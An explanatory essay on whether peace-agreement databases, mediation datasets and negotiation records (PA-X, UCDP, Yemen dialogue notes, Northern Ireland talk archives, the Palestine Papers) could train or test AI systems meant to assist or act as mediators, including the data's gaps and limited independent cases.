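# Could records of historical peace negotiations train or evaluate AI mediators?

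## What a mediator does and what an AI mediator would have to learn

In mediation, the parties to a dispute accept an outsider's help in reaching an agreement that the outsider cannot impose. It differs from negotiation, in which the parties deal with each other directly, and from arbitration, in which a third party decides the outcome. In an armed conflict, the mediator may be a United Nations envoy, a regional body such as the African Union, a government, or a private organisation such as the Carter Center or the Community of Sant'Egidio. An AI mediator is a computer system that does some or all of a mediator's work. Developers today would usually build one from a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. The agreements, notes, memoirs and statistics from past peace negotiations are the obvious material for building such a system or checking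 its advice, but whether they are good enough depends first on what a mediator does.

The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) treats the parties' consent as the foundation of mediation. Parties may consent in stages, agreeing at first to discuss a single issue, and they may withdraw consent later, for instance when an armed group splits. Mediators are usually free to propose procedure, such as where to meet and in what order to discuss the issues. How free they are to propose the substance of a settlement varies from case to case and can change during the talks.

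A peace process comprises all the talks, agreements and implementation in one conflict. It often begins with informal "talks about talks" and may then produce a ceasefire, a deal on procedure and eventually a comprehensive settlement, so one process can yield many agreements of very different importance. *A Manual for UN Mediators* (Peck, 2010), which draws on long interviews with UN envoys, reports that the mediator in El Salvador shuttled between the two sides for eight weeks just to settle the rules of the negotiation.

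Diplomats also sort talks by the participants' standing. Track 1 means official talks. Track 2, a term the US diplomat Joseph Montville coined in 1981, means talks among people without official standing. In track 1.5, officials take part unofficially. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) recommends track 1.5 for trying out ideas before they enter official policy, and as a channel that stays open if track 1 breaks down. People use these terms loosely, according to a USIP handbook on track 2. Unofficial talks can matter a good deal to official ones. During the conflict between Ethiopia and Eritrea, mediators brought Orthodox, Catholic, Evangelical and Muslim leaders from both countries to a remote spot north of Oslo. At first the guests would speak only to their compatriots. One of Peck's envoys credits the meeting with helping to bring the political leaders to talks.

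### Adviser or mediator in its own right

An AI system could advise a human mediator, reading documents and suggesting options while the mediator makes the decisions, or it could address the parties itself. In *When Mediators Need Machines (and Vice Versa)*, Hirblinger (2022) argued for studying AI as part of a joint human and machine effort rather than as a stand-alone mediator. Some of the article's technical doubts are now out of date. Hirblinger wrote it in 2021 and treated the machine drafting of entire peace agreements as close to a thought experiment, whereas a current language model will produce a plausible draft on request. Hirblinger also argued that machine-generated knowledge matters little unless the people in the peace process accept and use it, which is still true.

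An AI adviser needs knowledge of cases and sound judgement about them. A system that speaks to the parties must also learn how a mediator behaves, which Peck's envoys describe in great detail. One rehearsed with the interpreter before every meeting, sometimes two or three times, until the tone of voice was right. Another listened to each party as if he knew nothing about the region, so that nobody would feel he had already made up his mind. A written summary of a meeting records very little of this behaviour.

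Errors also do more harm when the system mediates than when it advises a mediator. A foolish suggestion from an adviser wastes a few minutes of the staff's time. But a mediator who puts a proposal to both delegations in a joint session looks partial if only one accepts it, which is why many of Peck's envoys preferred to test ideas with each side separately.

AI is already used around peace talks, mostly as an adviser. *Re-Programming Peace* (Mathen and Sharma, 2025) describes online dialogues in Libya and Yemen in which UN staff used AI to analyse thousands of public responses. It also describes tools that identify the issues in negotiation transcripts or estimate how far apart the parties are. There are now chat assistants made for peace talks, such as Akord AI. The AI Negotiation Forum, a group of practitioners and researchers, says AI is entering negotiation and diplomacy "at high speed"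 and opened a global survey of negotiators in October 2026 to find out how.

Parties to negotiations use AI too. On 27 November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's special representative for investment and economic cooperation with foreign countries, told journalists that AI helps in preparing for international talks. He said a negotiator can load data into a model, ask what an agreement might look like, and then ask how to make the text reflect Russia's position more fully and with better arguments. He added that people must always check the result. In *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026), the Russian state newswire ПРАЙМ reported the remarks as being about international talks in general. *Представитель Путина признался, что привлекает ИИ к работе над мирными соглашениями* (Фургалец, 2026), published by the Ukrainian outlet Focus, treats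 them as an admission about the Ukraine peace deal. Dmitriev's quoted words do not mention Ukraine, and he did not name the model he uses.

This is negotiation support for one side, which requires different learning from mediation. A system that improves a draft for Moscow only has to satisfy Moscow, while a mediator's draft has to be tolerable to every party whose signature it needs. A system trained on one delegation's papers could therefore become a skilled advocate but remain a poor mediator.

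### What each task requires

Peck's account of El Salvador gives a good example of a mediator's move. The guerrilla movement, the FMLN, wanted a number of army officers expelled, and the government refused. The UN mediator proposed a commission to evaluate the officer corps. The Secretary-General would appoint its members after consulting both sides. The commission's work led to major changes in the staff of the armed forces, a large cut in the size of the forces, and the dismantling of special battalions from the war years.

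To learn from this episode, a system needs the situation (the deadlock over the officers), the mediator's move (the commission) and the consequence (the changes in the army). It also needs the other moves the mediator could have made at that moment, which Peck's account does not give. Perhaps three other proposals would have worked equally well because both sides were by then desperate to settle, or perhaps the mediator had already tried two of them and failed. Without this information, the system cannot learn whether the commission worked because it was an exceptionally good idea or because the two sides were ready to agree.

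People who train human mediators also try to match methods to circumstances. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023) offers practitioners a "contingency model", a guide to which form of unofficial dialogue might be useful in which circumstances. A machine would have to learn a much more detailed version of that guide, and the details it needs differ from task to task.

To analyse a conflict, a mediator has to work out the interests and fears behind the parties' positions (the demands they announce). In Bougainville, an island region of Papua New Guinea, the national government wanted to keep a single police force. Many Bougainvilleans would not tolerate the old police presence, because they believed the police were responsible for more atrocities than the army was. To learn this kind of analysis, an AI system needs records of what each side said in public and in private,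 how the mediator interpreted it at the time, other plausible interpretations, and later evidence of which one was right.

Tracking positions is the same work continued over months. Issues often depend on each other. In Bougainville, neither the talks on autonomy nor those on a referendum could advance without progress on the other. Many mediators also work by the rule that "nothing is decided until everything is decided", so a party may reopen a point it conceded months earlier. And parties do not always tell the mediator the truth. A useful record therefore dates each statement and shows who made it and to whom. It also shows whether the party later kept to its position or gave way, from which a learner could come to tell a firm refusal from a bargaining pose.

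Mediators face a trade-off in choosing whom to invite. According to the United Nations, groups left out have more reason to wreck the process, but each added participant makes it slower and more complicated. Some groups can contribute without joining the talks. Guatemala's Assembly of Civil Society stayed out of the negotiating room but supplied background papers and gave a non-binding opinion on each agreement. To learn from such choices, an AI would need records showing which groups the mediator considered and left out, and what those groups did afterwards.

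Timing an intervention is perhaps the hardest task to learn from any archive. Scholars of mediation use "ripeness" for the point at which the parties judge that talks will serve them better than more fighting. The classic sign is a stalemate that hurts both sides. Peck objects that waiting for such a stalemate has led to deaths and has sometimes made a conflict more entrenched, and that a new leader or a change in the region can also create an opportunity for talks. To settle that disagreement with data, a learner would need records of when mediators held back or had their offers of help refused, but such occasions tend to leave few written records.

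Whether delegations accept a trade, or a new idea like the Salvadoran commission, depends on who they think proposed it. They often reject a proposal simply because it comes from the enemy, so mediators ask each side for its good ideas and present them as their own. For an AI to learn this, the record must show where an idea came from as well as who put it forward. That information is mostly in the notes of separate meetings. One of Peck's mediators estimated that separate discussions with each party made up 80 percent of the work in Guatemala, and a complete transcript of the joint sessions would include none of those discussions.

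Drafting looks like the task best suited to a language model. The United Nations asks for texts to be as precise as possible, to leave less to fight over during implementation. But mediators also choose words to avoid terms that a party won't accept. Indonesia had opposed a referendum in East Timor for years, so the UN called the vote a "popular consultation", although it followed the rules of a referendum, with one person, one vote and only the Timorese voting. In Guatemala, the president accepted a truth commission once it was called a "Historical Clarification Commission" and would not cover his own time in office. A model trained only on final agreements can learn these phrases, but to learn when to use them, it also needs the earlier drafts and the objections that led to their rejection.

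Planning implementation means writing timetables, monitoring and a way to settle later disputes into the agreement. The consequences appear over years and are often observed by people who did not run the talks. To learn from them, an AI mediator would need a record of what followed from each clause.

The table lists these needs with the records that might meet them. A talk record here means a transcript, notes or minutes showing who said what, not the agreement that came out of the talks.

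| Task | What the learner has to see | Records that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing the conflict | Public demands, private concerns, how well the mediator's reading held up | Mediators' own analyses, interviews, later histories |
| Tracking positions | Who took which line, on what date, before whom | Talk records, written proposals |
| Choosing whom to invite | Groups considered, groups left out, their later conduct | Planning papers, participant lists, data on violence |
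| Timing an intervention | Offers made, refused and held back, with the state of the war | Diplomatic cables, mediation datasets |
| Proposing a trade | The idea, its real and apparent author, the replies, the rejected options | Notes of separate meetings |
| Drafting text | Each change of wording and the objection behind it | Successive drafts with comments |
| Planning implementation | Each promise, its deadline and what the parties then did | Agreements joined to monitoring reports |

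### Training and testing make different demands

Engineers can use such records when training, running or testing a model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of the behaviour wanted, which here might pair a description of a deadlock with a good mediator's next step. A reward is a score for the model's output that training aims to increase. Someone has to decide what the score should measure, such as whether the parties sign an agreement or whether five years pass without fighting. Retrieval lets a model look up documents when it answers, without changing the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule that researchers can use to compare systems.

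Retrieval requires the least from the records. During the East Timor talks, the UN's personal representative commissioned an expert to describe nine autonomy arrangements, among them the Åland Islands, Hong Kong and Puerto Rico, and gave the delegations the results to consider. A model with a searchable library of agreements could write a first draft of that paper without records of what the mediators had said or which alternatives they had dropped. Fine-tuning for the more delicate tasks needs many examples that record both the situation and the mediator's move, and training by reward needs a measure of success that people trust.

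Training and testing therefore have to be judged separately. Full notes on twenty peace processes would be far too little to teach a system how to mediate in general, because they could not cover the variety of wars, parties and mediators. They could still make a useful test, because experienced mediators could read the situation at a given date and mark the system's advice, even where nobody knows what an untried alternative would have brought. A large collection of published agreements can teach a model the form and vocabulary of a ceasefire or a power-sharing clause, but it makes a weak test, because the pretraining data probably included many of the texts, along with accounts of how the conflicts ended. It is also unsafe to use the same case for both training and testing. A system trained on the Salvadoran talks may do well on a question about them from memory alone, so anyone with a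 small archive has to decide at the start which cases to hold back for testing.

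## Peace agreements and mediation datasets: what they hold

The PA-X Peace Agreements Database, run by a team at the University of Edinburgh, is the largest public collection of peace agreements. Version 10, released in April 2026, holds 2,257 agreements from more than 170 peace processes between 1990 and the end of 2025, according to PA-X's *Downloads* page (2026). The team counts any formal, public document that aims to help end a conflict and that some or all of the parties have agreed to. This includes local truces between villages, deals on who will attend the talks, full settlements and some national constitutions.

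The PA-X database is reasonably up to date. PeaceRep, the research programme behind it, reports in *PA-X Peace Agreement Database and Dataset now updated to Version 10* that the new version added 113 texts, 63 of them signed in 2025. Thirty of those came from Colombia and 11 from the conflict in eastern Congo. For each agreement, PA-X offers a PDF of the document, a machine-readable English text, and a row of data in which human coders have marked about 230 subjects, such as elections, amnesties or power-sharing.

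Badanjak (2021), in *PA-X Peace Agreements Database*, explains how staff turn a document into a database entry. They first catalogue it, translate it and convert it to plain text, then decide whether it meets the database's definition of a peace agreement. If it does, a coder fills in the data points using a manual. In 2021 there were 271 data points per agreement. When a provision is hard to classify, the coder asks the lead investigator, whose answer all the other coders can see. This makes the codes fairly consistent, which matters if they are used as training labels.

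Only 116 of the 1,915 agreements Badanjak counted in 2021 were comprehensive settlements, which is what people usually mean by a peace agreement. Another 521 dealt with preparations for talks or the process itself, 494 settled some of the issues, 399 were ceasefires, and 337 carried out or renegotiated earlier deals. The rest were mostly short renewals.

### Other datasets

UN Peacemaker, the United Nations' website for mediators, held about 800 agreements at the time of Badanjak's comparison. It has full texts and a search tool but no coded dataset. Its main advantage over PA-X is that it includes older agreements, the earliest from 1897.

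The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a long-running Swedish project that records wars and their casualties, has a narrower collection, with far fewer texts than PA-X. It includes an agreement only if at least two of the main warring parties signed it and the text deals with the issue they are fighting over or sets out a process for doing so. Version 19.1 had 355 agreements from 1975 to 2018. The current version, 22.2, runs to 2021, and UCDP repaired its links to the full texts in May 2026. According to Högbladh's *UCDP Peace Agreement Dataset Codebook*, the coders record which people signed and which outsiders took part as mediators or signatories. They also record whether the agreement later ended and how, for instance which side went back to violence, so UCDP has more information than PA-X about what happened to its agreements.

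The Peace Accords Matrix, from the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame, goes further in that direction but covers only comprehensive accords. *Annualized implementation data on comprehensive intrastate peace accords, 1989–2012* (Joshi, Quinn and Regan, 2015) tracks 51 kinds of provision in 34 accords for up to ten years after signature, scoring each year how far the parties had implemented them. Whether those scores fairly measure success is a separate problem. The Matrix's founders had mediators in mind as well as scholars, and Joshi and Darby suggest that it could help those trying to restart a stalled process.

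Unlike these collections, the Civil Wars Mediation dataset is mainly about mediators. DeRouen, Bercovitch and Pospieszna's *Introducing the Civil Wars Mediation (CWM) dataset* describes about 460 mediations during and after 319 episodes of civil war between 1946 and 2004. For each, coders recorded who the mediator was, how many earlier attempts there had been, what the mediation produced, and what the situation was two and five years later. About 24 percent of the mediations failed outright.

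The coders also sorted mediators' methods into three groups. The mediator mainly passed information between the parties in 39 percent of cases, mainly controlled procedure, such as the agenda and meeting place, in 53 percent, and was more directive in 8 percent. The coders used news archives and at first missed about 110 of the 460 cases, which they found only with the help of another team's dataset. The authors think the coders missed them because most were repeat mediations in the same conflict, which are easy to overlook in a newspaper.

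UCDP has a more detailed dataset on African conflicts from 1993 to 2007. It records interventions by outsiders day by day, with the type of intervention, the topic, and whether the outsider was dealing with the government, the rebels or both. It comes closest of the public datasets described here to a log of a mediator's work, though it doesn't include what anyone proposed. Ari (2022) built another dataset, of negotiations in civil conflicts worldwide from 1975 to 2013.

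Some researchers have instead coded a single subject in more depth. Disarmament, demobilisation and reintegration, or DDR, means collecting fighters' weapons, disbanding their units and helping them return to civilian life. Earlier datasets usually marked it only as present or absent, so UCDP's coders enter a "yes" even if only one side has to disarm. Palik, Rivera Celestino and colleagues (2025) coded the parts separately in *Disarmament, demobilization, and reintegration in peace agreements (1975–2021)* and found that 47 percent of agreements contain at least one part but only 26.9 percent contain all three. In *Costly Concessions*, Palik (2025) compared the 78 full provisions among 292 agreements. Only 11 percent of those provisions mention women associated with armed groups, and 55 percent set up a national commission to run the programme. A mediator's adviser can use such detail to see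 what drafters commonly forget.

| Dataset | What one entry describes | Size | Period | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-X | An agreement | 2,257 agreements | 1990–2025 | Version 10, April 2026 |
| UN Peacemaker | An agreement | About 800 agreements | 1897–2017 | Website, as Badanjak found it in 2021 |
| UCDP Peace Agreement Dataset | An agreement between main warring parties | 355 agreements in version 19.1 | 1975–2021 | Version 22.2, May 2026 |
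| Peace Accords Matrix implementation data | A year in the life of an accord's provisions | 34 accords, 51 kinds of provision | 1989–2012 | 2015 release |
| Civil Wars Mediation | A mediation | About 460 mediations | 1946–2004 | Original release, with an extension under way |
| DDR dataset | An agreement's disarmament provisions | 292 agreements | 1975–2021 | 2025 release |

### One agreement as a row of data

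In December 2018 the government of Yemen and the Houthi movement agreed on a ceasefire for the port city of Hodeidah, through which most of the country's food imports passed. PA-X's entry, *Agreement on the City of Hodeidah and Ports of Hodeidah* (2018), lists the date (13 December), the two parties, and the peace process to which the agreement belongs. It also includes a short description and a link to the document in English and Arabic. The coders classed the agreement as an interim arrangement whose main purpose was a ceasefire. They also coded it in detail by subject, entering "No specific mention" under children and youth, for example.

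The field for third parties contains only a dash. It is also blank for PA-X's *Stockholm Agreement* (2018), a companion document that the same parties agreed on the same day. Yet the opening lines of that agreement refer to consultations "under the auspices of the United Nations" from 6 to 13 December and include thanks to Sweden for hosting them. According to the UN Digital Library's *Stockholm Agreement (2018)*, the Secretary-General's Special Envoy for Yemen convened the talks.

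Perhaps the coders left the field blank because no outsider signed. But a developer who took a blank to mean "no mediator" would misclassify a UN mediation as unmediated. The mistake is easy to correct here because the text mentions the UN, but it would be much harder to correct if a mediator had asked not to be named in the document.

A learner also needs to know which wordings the delegations rejected, which side gave way first over the port, and what the envoy suggested in those eight days and to whom. Correcting the row would not supply this information. Badanjak names drafts as one of the main gaps in PA-X, since they would show each side's starting position and where it might compromise, but negotiators generally keep them confidential.

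When a peace process produces several signed texts, they preserve some of the sequence of negotiation. *Peace Processes and Their Agreements* (Bell and Wise, 2022) found that a fifth of the agreements made before full negotiations refer to power-sharing. In Bosnia, Burundi, Nepal, Northern Ireland and the Philippines, the later comprehensive agreements contained similar arrangements. A researcher can therefore follow power-sharing from one signed text to the next, sometimes over years. The texts still don't record what happened between signings, when most of the mediation takes place.

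### How many separate cases there are

A collection of 2,257 agreements supports weaker statistical conclusions than its size suggests, because agreements from one peace process share a war, most of the same parties and often the same mediator, and later texts repeat or amend earlier ones. Bosnia had at least 44 written ceasefires before the Dayton agreement of 1995, according to Bell and Wise, and most of them failed. They are not 44 independent tests of how to stop a war. A single agreement can also occupy several rows. In Version 3 of PA-X, the Israeli-Palestinian agreement known as Oslo II took up eight, one for the main text and one for each of its seven annexes.

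Statisticians have a standard correction for this. Suppose a dataset has n agreements in equal groups of m, and let r be the correlation between two agreements in the same group on whatever the researcher is measuring. If r is 0, agreements in a group are no more alike than agreements from different processes. If r is 1, they are all the same, so the second tells the researcher nothing new. The number of independent cases that would give an equally precise average is

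n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

The variance of an average of n independent cases is the variance of one case divided by n. When agreements fall into groups of m, with correlation r within each group, they share part of their error, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)r. The effective sample size is n divided by that factor.

If PA-X's 2,257 agreements were divided equally among its 170 peace processes, each process would have about 13.3 agreements (m). A weak correlation of r = 0.1 between agreements in the same process would reduce the effective sample to about 1,013 independent cases. At r = 0.5 it would be about 316, and at r = 1 it would be 170, one for each process.

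The right value of r depends on the question. If a researcher asks whether war resumed within five years of the last agreement, every text in a process has the same answer, so r is 1 and the sample is at most 170. The wording of a prisoner-exchange clause may vary a good deal between texts in the same process, which would make r lower. A model can therefore learn more from PA-X about how people write agreements than about which peace processes succeed.

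These figures are also too high, because real processes vary widely in size. If 20 of the 170 processes accounted for half of the texts, for example, r = 0.5 would leave about 137 independent cases instead of 316.

The other datasets also contain many records that are not independent. The Peace Accords Matrix could have as many as 17,340 yearly scores (51 kinds of provision in 34 accords, with up to ten years of follow-up), but they all come from 34 settlements. DeRouen and colleagues' figures imply that the 460 mediations in the Civil Wars Mediation data come from only 92 of the 319 war episodes, an average of five per mediated episode. If mediations in the same episode are correlated at r = 0.5, the 460 are equivalent to about 153 independent ones.

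This arithmetic assumes that everyone agrees on where one peace process ends and the next begins, and they don't. Kapshuk (2020), in *Conceptual Ambiguity in Coding the Categories of Peace Agreement and Peace Process*, compared UCDP version 19.1 with PA-X Version 3. UCDP's 355 agreements formed 142 processes, or 2.5 agreements each. PA-X's 1,832 formed 158, or more than 11 each. Part of the difference arises because PA-X accepts more kinds of document, so Kapshuk also looked at the 314 agreements that appear in both. UCDP's coders had divided them into 108 processes and PA-X's into 70. With r = 0.5, the same 314 texts would be worth about 161 independent cases under the first grouping and 114 under the second. (The true gap is probably smaller, since agreements in PA-X's broader groups are likely to be less alike.)

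The way agreements are grouped into peace processes can change a finding as well as its precision. Liberia had two civil wars, one ending in the 1990s and the other in 2003. PA-X groups the 13 Liberian agreements that appear in both datasets into one process, while UCDP splits them into four. Only the final agreement of 2003 provides for a truth commission and for reconciliation, so the share of Liberian processes with a truth commission provision is 100 percent under PA-X's grouping and 25 percent under UCDP's. Across all 314 agreements, 42 percent of processes include reconciliation measures under PA-X's grouping and 31 percent under UCDP's.

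Colombia is a more worrying example because it bears on what a mediator should do next. In December 2015 the government and the FARC guerrillas reached an agreement on the victims of the conflict, and in 2016 they signed a final peace. PA-X records both agreements in one process, but UCDP splits them between two, so in its data the victims' agreement belongs to a process that never reached a full settlement. Kapshuk points out that an analyst could conclude from PA-X that dealing with victims goes along with reaching a final deal, and from UCDP that it does not. A model trained on either dataset would pick up whichever conclusion its dataset supports, without anyone noticing.

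UCDP and PA-X both sometimes group agreements wrongly. UCDP puts the first and second Oslo agreements in separate processes, although the second continued the first. PA-X puts Uganda's talks with one rebel group, which ended in 2002, in the same process as its talks with the Lord's Resistance Army several years later. The two groupings match for 33 of the 63 conflicts that Kapshuk compared, and those would be the safest place to start. For the other 30, a developer who wants to keep some cases back for testing should use the broader grouping. Otherwise a model could be trained on Liberia's agreements of the 1990s and then tested on the 2003 agreement, when the training data already covered much of the background.

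### What a system can do with this material

These collections are best suited to finding precedents. *PA-X Codebook, Version 8* (Bell, Badanjak and colleagues, 2024) has separate codes for merging two armies, giving them a joint command and dividing posts between them in proportion. It also distinguishes regional autonomy from a federal system. A mediator's staff could search for every agreement that combined a joint command with regional autonomy, then read how each one worded it. A language model makes such a search easier for people who don't know the codes, and every answer can include the original text for someone to check. The problem of independent cases hardly matters here, because a mediator looking for a workable clause needs only one good example.

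Not all the precedents mediators use come from peace agreements. Several of the autonomy arrangements in the UN's paper for the East Timor talks predate 1990 and did not result from the kind of peace process that PA-X covers. A search tool for mediators would also need to include constitutions, statutes and older treaties.

Drafting is the next best use, although a model would have far fewer comprehensive settlements to imitate (little more than a hundred) than ceasefires (hundreds), and the settlements are the longest and most complicated texts. Also, where the parties signed in Arabic or Spanish, the English corpus contains a translator's wording, and the ambiguity that made a sentence acceptable to both sides may exist only in the original. PA-X keeps the originals, but its machine-readable text is in English.

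The codes could also be used to test how well a model reads agreements. With 2,257 agreements and about 230 subjects, PA-X contains roughly half a million human judgements about whether a text deals with a subject and, for some subjects, how seriously. Reconciliation, for instance, has three levels, so a vague call for it is coded lower than a commission with a mandate. A developer could give a model the agreements without the codes and measure how often it agrees with the coders. This would be a useful check on an assistant meant to tell a delegation what is in a 60-page draft, but it would not measure the assistant's judgement as a mediator.

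The datasets are more useful for planning implementation when combined. Each PA-X row has fields for the matching records in UCDP and the Peace Accords Matrix. Where a match exists, a system can link a clause's wording to what the parties did about it over the next ten years. This is possible for a few dozen accords at most. That is enough to warn a drafter that parties have often failed to keep a certain kind of promise, but too few to predict whether they will keep it this time.

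The datasets are of very little use for tasks that depend on the talks themselves. A list of signatories doesn't show which groups the mediator considered and left out. The Civil Wars Mediation data include dates, but DeRouen and colleagues concentrated on mediations that took place and set aside offers and invitations. The data therefore can't show when a mediator would have done better to wait. The datasets also don't help much with deciding what to propose. The commission that broke the deadlock over army officers in El Salvador would appear in the mediation data, if at all, as part of a case with one of three labels for the mediator's main strategy. The label for directive mediation covers only about 37 cases in nearly sixty years.

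A developer might try to get round this by training a model to write the next agreement in a peace process from the earlier ones. PA-X has enough material to attempt it. But the model would learn to predict what the parties signed rather than what a mediator should suggest, and the texts it learned to imitate would include the failed Bosnian ceasefires.

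## Records of the talks themselves

A developer needs notes or minutes of the talks to find out what a mediator did between one signed text and the next, but few are public. The fullest account of software analyzing such notes comes from Yemen, where civil war broke out in 2014.

### The Yemen dialogues

In *Machine Learning for Mediation in Armed Conflicts*, Arana-Catania, van Lier and Procter (2021) described their project as the first to apply modern machine learning to data from a mediation still under way. Their later version (2022) adds the mediators' reactions. The mediators were running track 1.5 and track 2 talks in support of the UN envoy. Their notetaker's notes on 14 sessions, six in 2018 and eight in 2019, came to 177,789 words, or about 12,700 a session.

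The notetaker wrote down who spoke, in what order, and the main arguments, but not verbatim, and left out hesitations and other sounds that would show a speaker's feelings. A professional translator put the Arabic into English. The researchers also had more than 30 meeting reports and the mediators' written analysis of the talks. They did not get permission to publish the notes.

They met the mediators every two weeks and built the software around what the mediators asked for. A program first turned the notes into a spreadsheet with one row per comment, showing the speaker, organisation and month. This step alone let the mediators look up everything a party had said in a given period.

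One tool then sorted the comments into 18 issues that the mediators had chosen, such as natural resources or the future of the South. The mediators and researchers picked search words for each issue, and the software added related words, so that a search for "State Institutions" also matched "ministry" and "district". It found the related words using embeddings, which are lists of numbers in which words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. The usual measure of similarity between two lists is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. The researchers accepted words scoring at least 0.4, and raised this threshold to as much as 0.6 when a search brought in more than 1,000 words.

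Several researchers had previously needed weeks to do this sorting. The software was less precise than they were, and it had difficulty separating closely related issues, such as the sequence of the negotiations and the sequence of the political transition. The study gives no error rate because the researchers judged the results by reviewing them with the mediators, not by comparing them with hand-labelled comments.

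Another tool identified issues without a preset list, by finding groups of words that tended to occur together. It found disarmament, representation and the role of the UN, none of which was a separate item on the mediators' list. The leader of the mediation team said the results "generally matched how we understood things to be at the time". That is some evidence that the software worked, but it also suggests that the mediators learned little from it.

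The most ambitious tool tried to measure how far apart the parties were on each issue. It used BERT, a 2018 language model, to turn everything a party had said on an issue into a single averaged list of numbers, then compared the parties' lists. It showed the results as graphs and as coloured grids comparing each pair of parties. Staff in the UN envoy's office liked the grids best.

This measure has two serious problems. It can miss disagreement, because a party that demands independence for the South and a party that rejects it will use many of the same words. Many of the gaps it finds between parties could also be noise, because when the researchers varied 10 percent of a party's text, the party's measured position moved by about the size of those gaps.

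The measure also depends on how much people say. In an appendix, the researchers averaged the word embeddings of a Father Brown book by G. K. Chesterton and of Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass*. The two averages grew more alike as they included more text, though the books have very little in common. In Yemen, the parties seemed to move closer together between 2018 and 2019, but the number of words per issue roughly doubled over the same period. The increase alone could make the parties look closer even if nobody had changed their mind. Arana-Catania and colleagues do advise checking the apparent convergence against the transcripts.

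The mediators were enthusiastic all the same. In a feedback session in April 2022, they said the analysis could help them set agendas, choose meeting formats and warn the parties which topics would be hardest. They had already shown it to outsiders, and according to the team, officials at the Foreign Office saw it as a potential way to measure whether the mediation was having an impact. The distance measure is far too uncertain for that. The mediators never tried the tools on new sessions, because the talks were suspended around the time the project ended.

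The study shows that software can help mediators analyse talks, but not that it can learn from them how to mediate. The models had learned language from Wikipedia, news articles and books, and the researchers used the notes only as material to sort and measure. Nobody labelled the mediators' moves or linked them to results, and none of the tools suggested what to do next. A current language model could read all 177,789 words at once and would probably separate the issues that these older methods confused, but it would still only be analysing the talks.

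### What the notes leave out

Arana-Catania and colleagues print a short anonymised extract in which representatives of three parties discuss how to reform Yemen's presidency. One says that a joint presidential council failed after 1990 because nobody had defined its powers, and wants many powers moved to local government. Another rejects any such council, saying that every one in Yemen's history failed and that war followed, but admits that the presidency has too much power and suggests vice-presidents with their own areas of responsibility. The third says that neither model is good or bad in itself, and that the current constitution applies until there is a new one.

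For a mediator, the important moment is the suggestion to have vice-presidents, which could be a real offer or a way to end the discussion. Someone in the room might have known which from the speaker's tone or a long silence afterwards, but the notes record neither. The mediator may have suggested the idea to the speaker privately the evening before, or the speaker's leaders may have approved it weeks earlier and been waiting for a chance to raise it.

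The mediator does not speak in the extract. A reader can't tell whether the mediator chose to let the argument continue, was about to step in, or had asked the question that started it, and the extract gives no reasons. Software can recover a little of the history behind the argument. "VP" and "VPs" are among the ten keywords of an issue that the Yemen tools found in the 2019 notes, so the idea was evidently being discussed that year, though its origin is still unknown.

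It is also hard to tell from the notes how firm an objection was. In April 2022 Yemen's president handed his powers to an eight-member presidential council, the form of leadership that the speaker had said would not work.

An audio recording would preserve tone and silences, although people might speak less freely if they knew they were being recorded. To preserve their reasons, mediators would have to write them down after each session.

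### Northern Ireland

The richest public record of talks is probably the one from Northern Ireland. The Quill Project at Pembroke College, Oxford, builds digital models of negotiations that let readers follow each proposal through each meeting. Its *Writing Peace* collection bases each model on official papers and adds private papers and later recollections. Archives held less of the material than the team had expected, so it spent much of the first eighteen months finding and scanning documents.

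Its most developed model covers the Brooke–Mayhew talks of 1991 and 1992, named after the two British ministers who ran them. *Northern Ireland Brooke–Mayhew Multi-Party Talks, 1991-1992* (Murray, Harris and colleagues, 2025) records 132 people, 370 documents and 1,245 decisions. The project's 2024 version, *Northern Ireland Brooke/Mayhew Talks 1991-1992*, includes 306 sessions. In *How Quill has developed my understanding of the Northern Ireland Peace Process*, a former team member recalls mapping the talks day by day from minutes in the archive of John Alderdice, who led one of the smaller parties.

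Unusually, the minutes of the chairman's separate meetings with each delegation also survive. According to the Quill Project, much of the real negotiating took place in these meetings. In each round, the chairman opened every meeting with almost the same agenda and a summary of the other parties' positions. The Quill Project therefore represents the chairman's office as a separate committee, which redrafts the conclusions of one meeting before passing them to the next delegation.

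Of the records in the public archives described here, this one comes closest to showing what a mediator did. A developer could compare what one delegation said with what the chairman then told another, and build training examples from the differences.

The examples would have drawbacks. In the talks on Northern Ireland's internal government, the chairman was a member of the British government's delegation, not an outsider. The talks ended without agreement, and the Quill Project notes in *The Brookes/Mayhew Talks* that much of the argument was about procedure, such as where to meet and who should attend. The focus on procedure is a lesser drawback, because settling procedure is a large part of a mediator's job. For the meetings between the British and Irish governments, the Quill Project's *British-Irish Bilateral Talks* has the dates but no record of the discussions.

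The 1996 to 1998 talks chaired by former US senator George Mitchell, which led to the Good Friday Agreement, would be a better example of success. Quill Project's *Northern Ireland Multi-Party Talks June 1996–April 1998* lists 12 delegations and 115 individuals, but its timeline had not yet been published in 2025. Many of the documents exist only as scans. CAIN, an online archive at Ulster University, lists records by the independent chairmen's notetakers as PDFs of about ten pages each. For the 1992 talks, CAIN lists both a politician's handwritten notes and the secretariat's official record, so a researcher can check one against the other.

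Murray and Yenk (2025), in *Archiving Conflict and Reconciliation*, surveyed 21 archives and found the papers of the Northern Ireland peace process scattered among state archives, universities, volunteer groups and family homes. People told the project about boxes in garages and attics. The project's index of the surviving material has more than 2,000 entries, some for single items and others for whole collections. Archivists said cataloguing 1,000 pages takes from several days to ten weeks. Murray and Yenk also warn that a party concerned about its legacy can shape the record by making sure its own papers reach an archive. A model trained on these records would learn most about the parties whose papers were best preserved.

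### Leaks, official histories and memoirs

In January 2011 Al Jazeera (2011) began publishing the Palestine Papers, a leak of files on the Israeli-Palestinian negotiations from 1999 to 2010. Transcend's *FAQ* counts 1,684 documents, including 275 sets of minutes, 690 internal e-mails and 64 draft agreements. Most are in English, the language the negotiators normally spoke with each other, so there is less translation to distort them than in Yemen. Palestinian officials and lawyers wrote them, according to DW's *Al-Jazeera leaks* (2011), and some contain long verbatim passages. The e-mails and preparatory notes are especially useful for training because they give the Palestinian side's reasons. There is no equivalent for the Israelis or the Americans.

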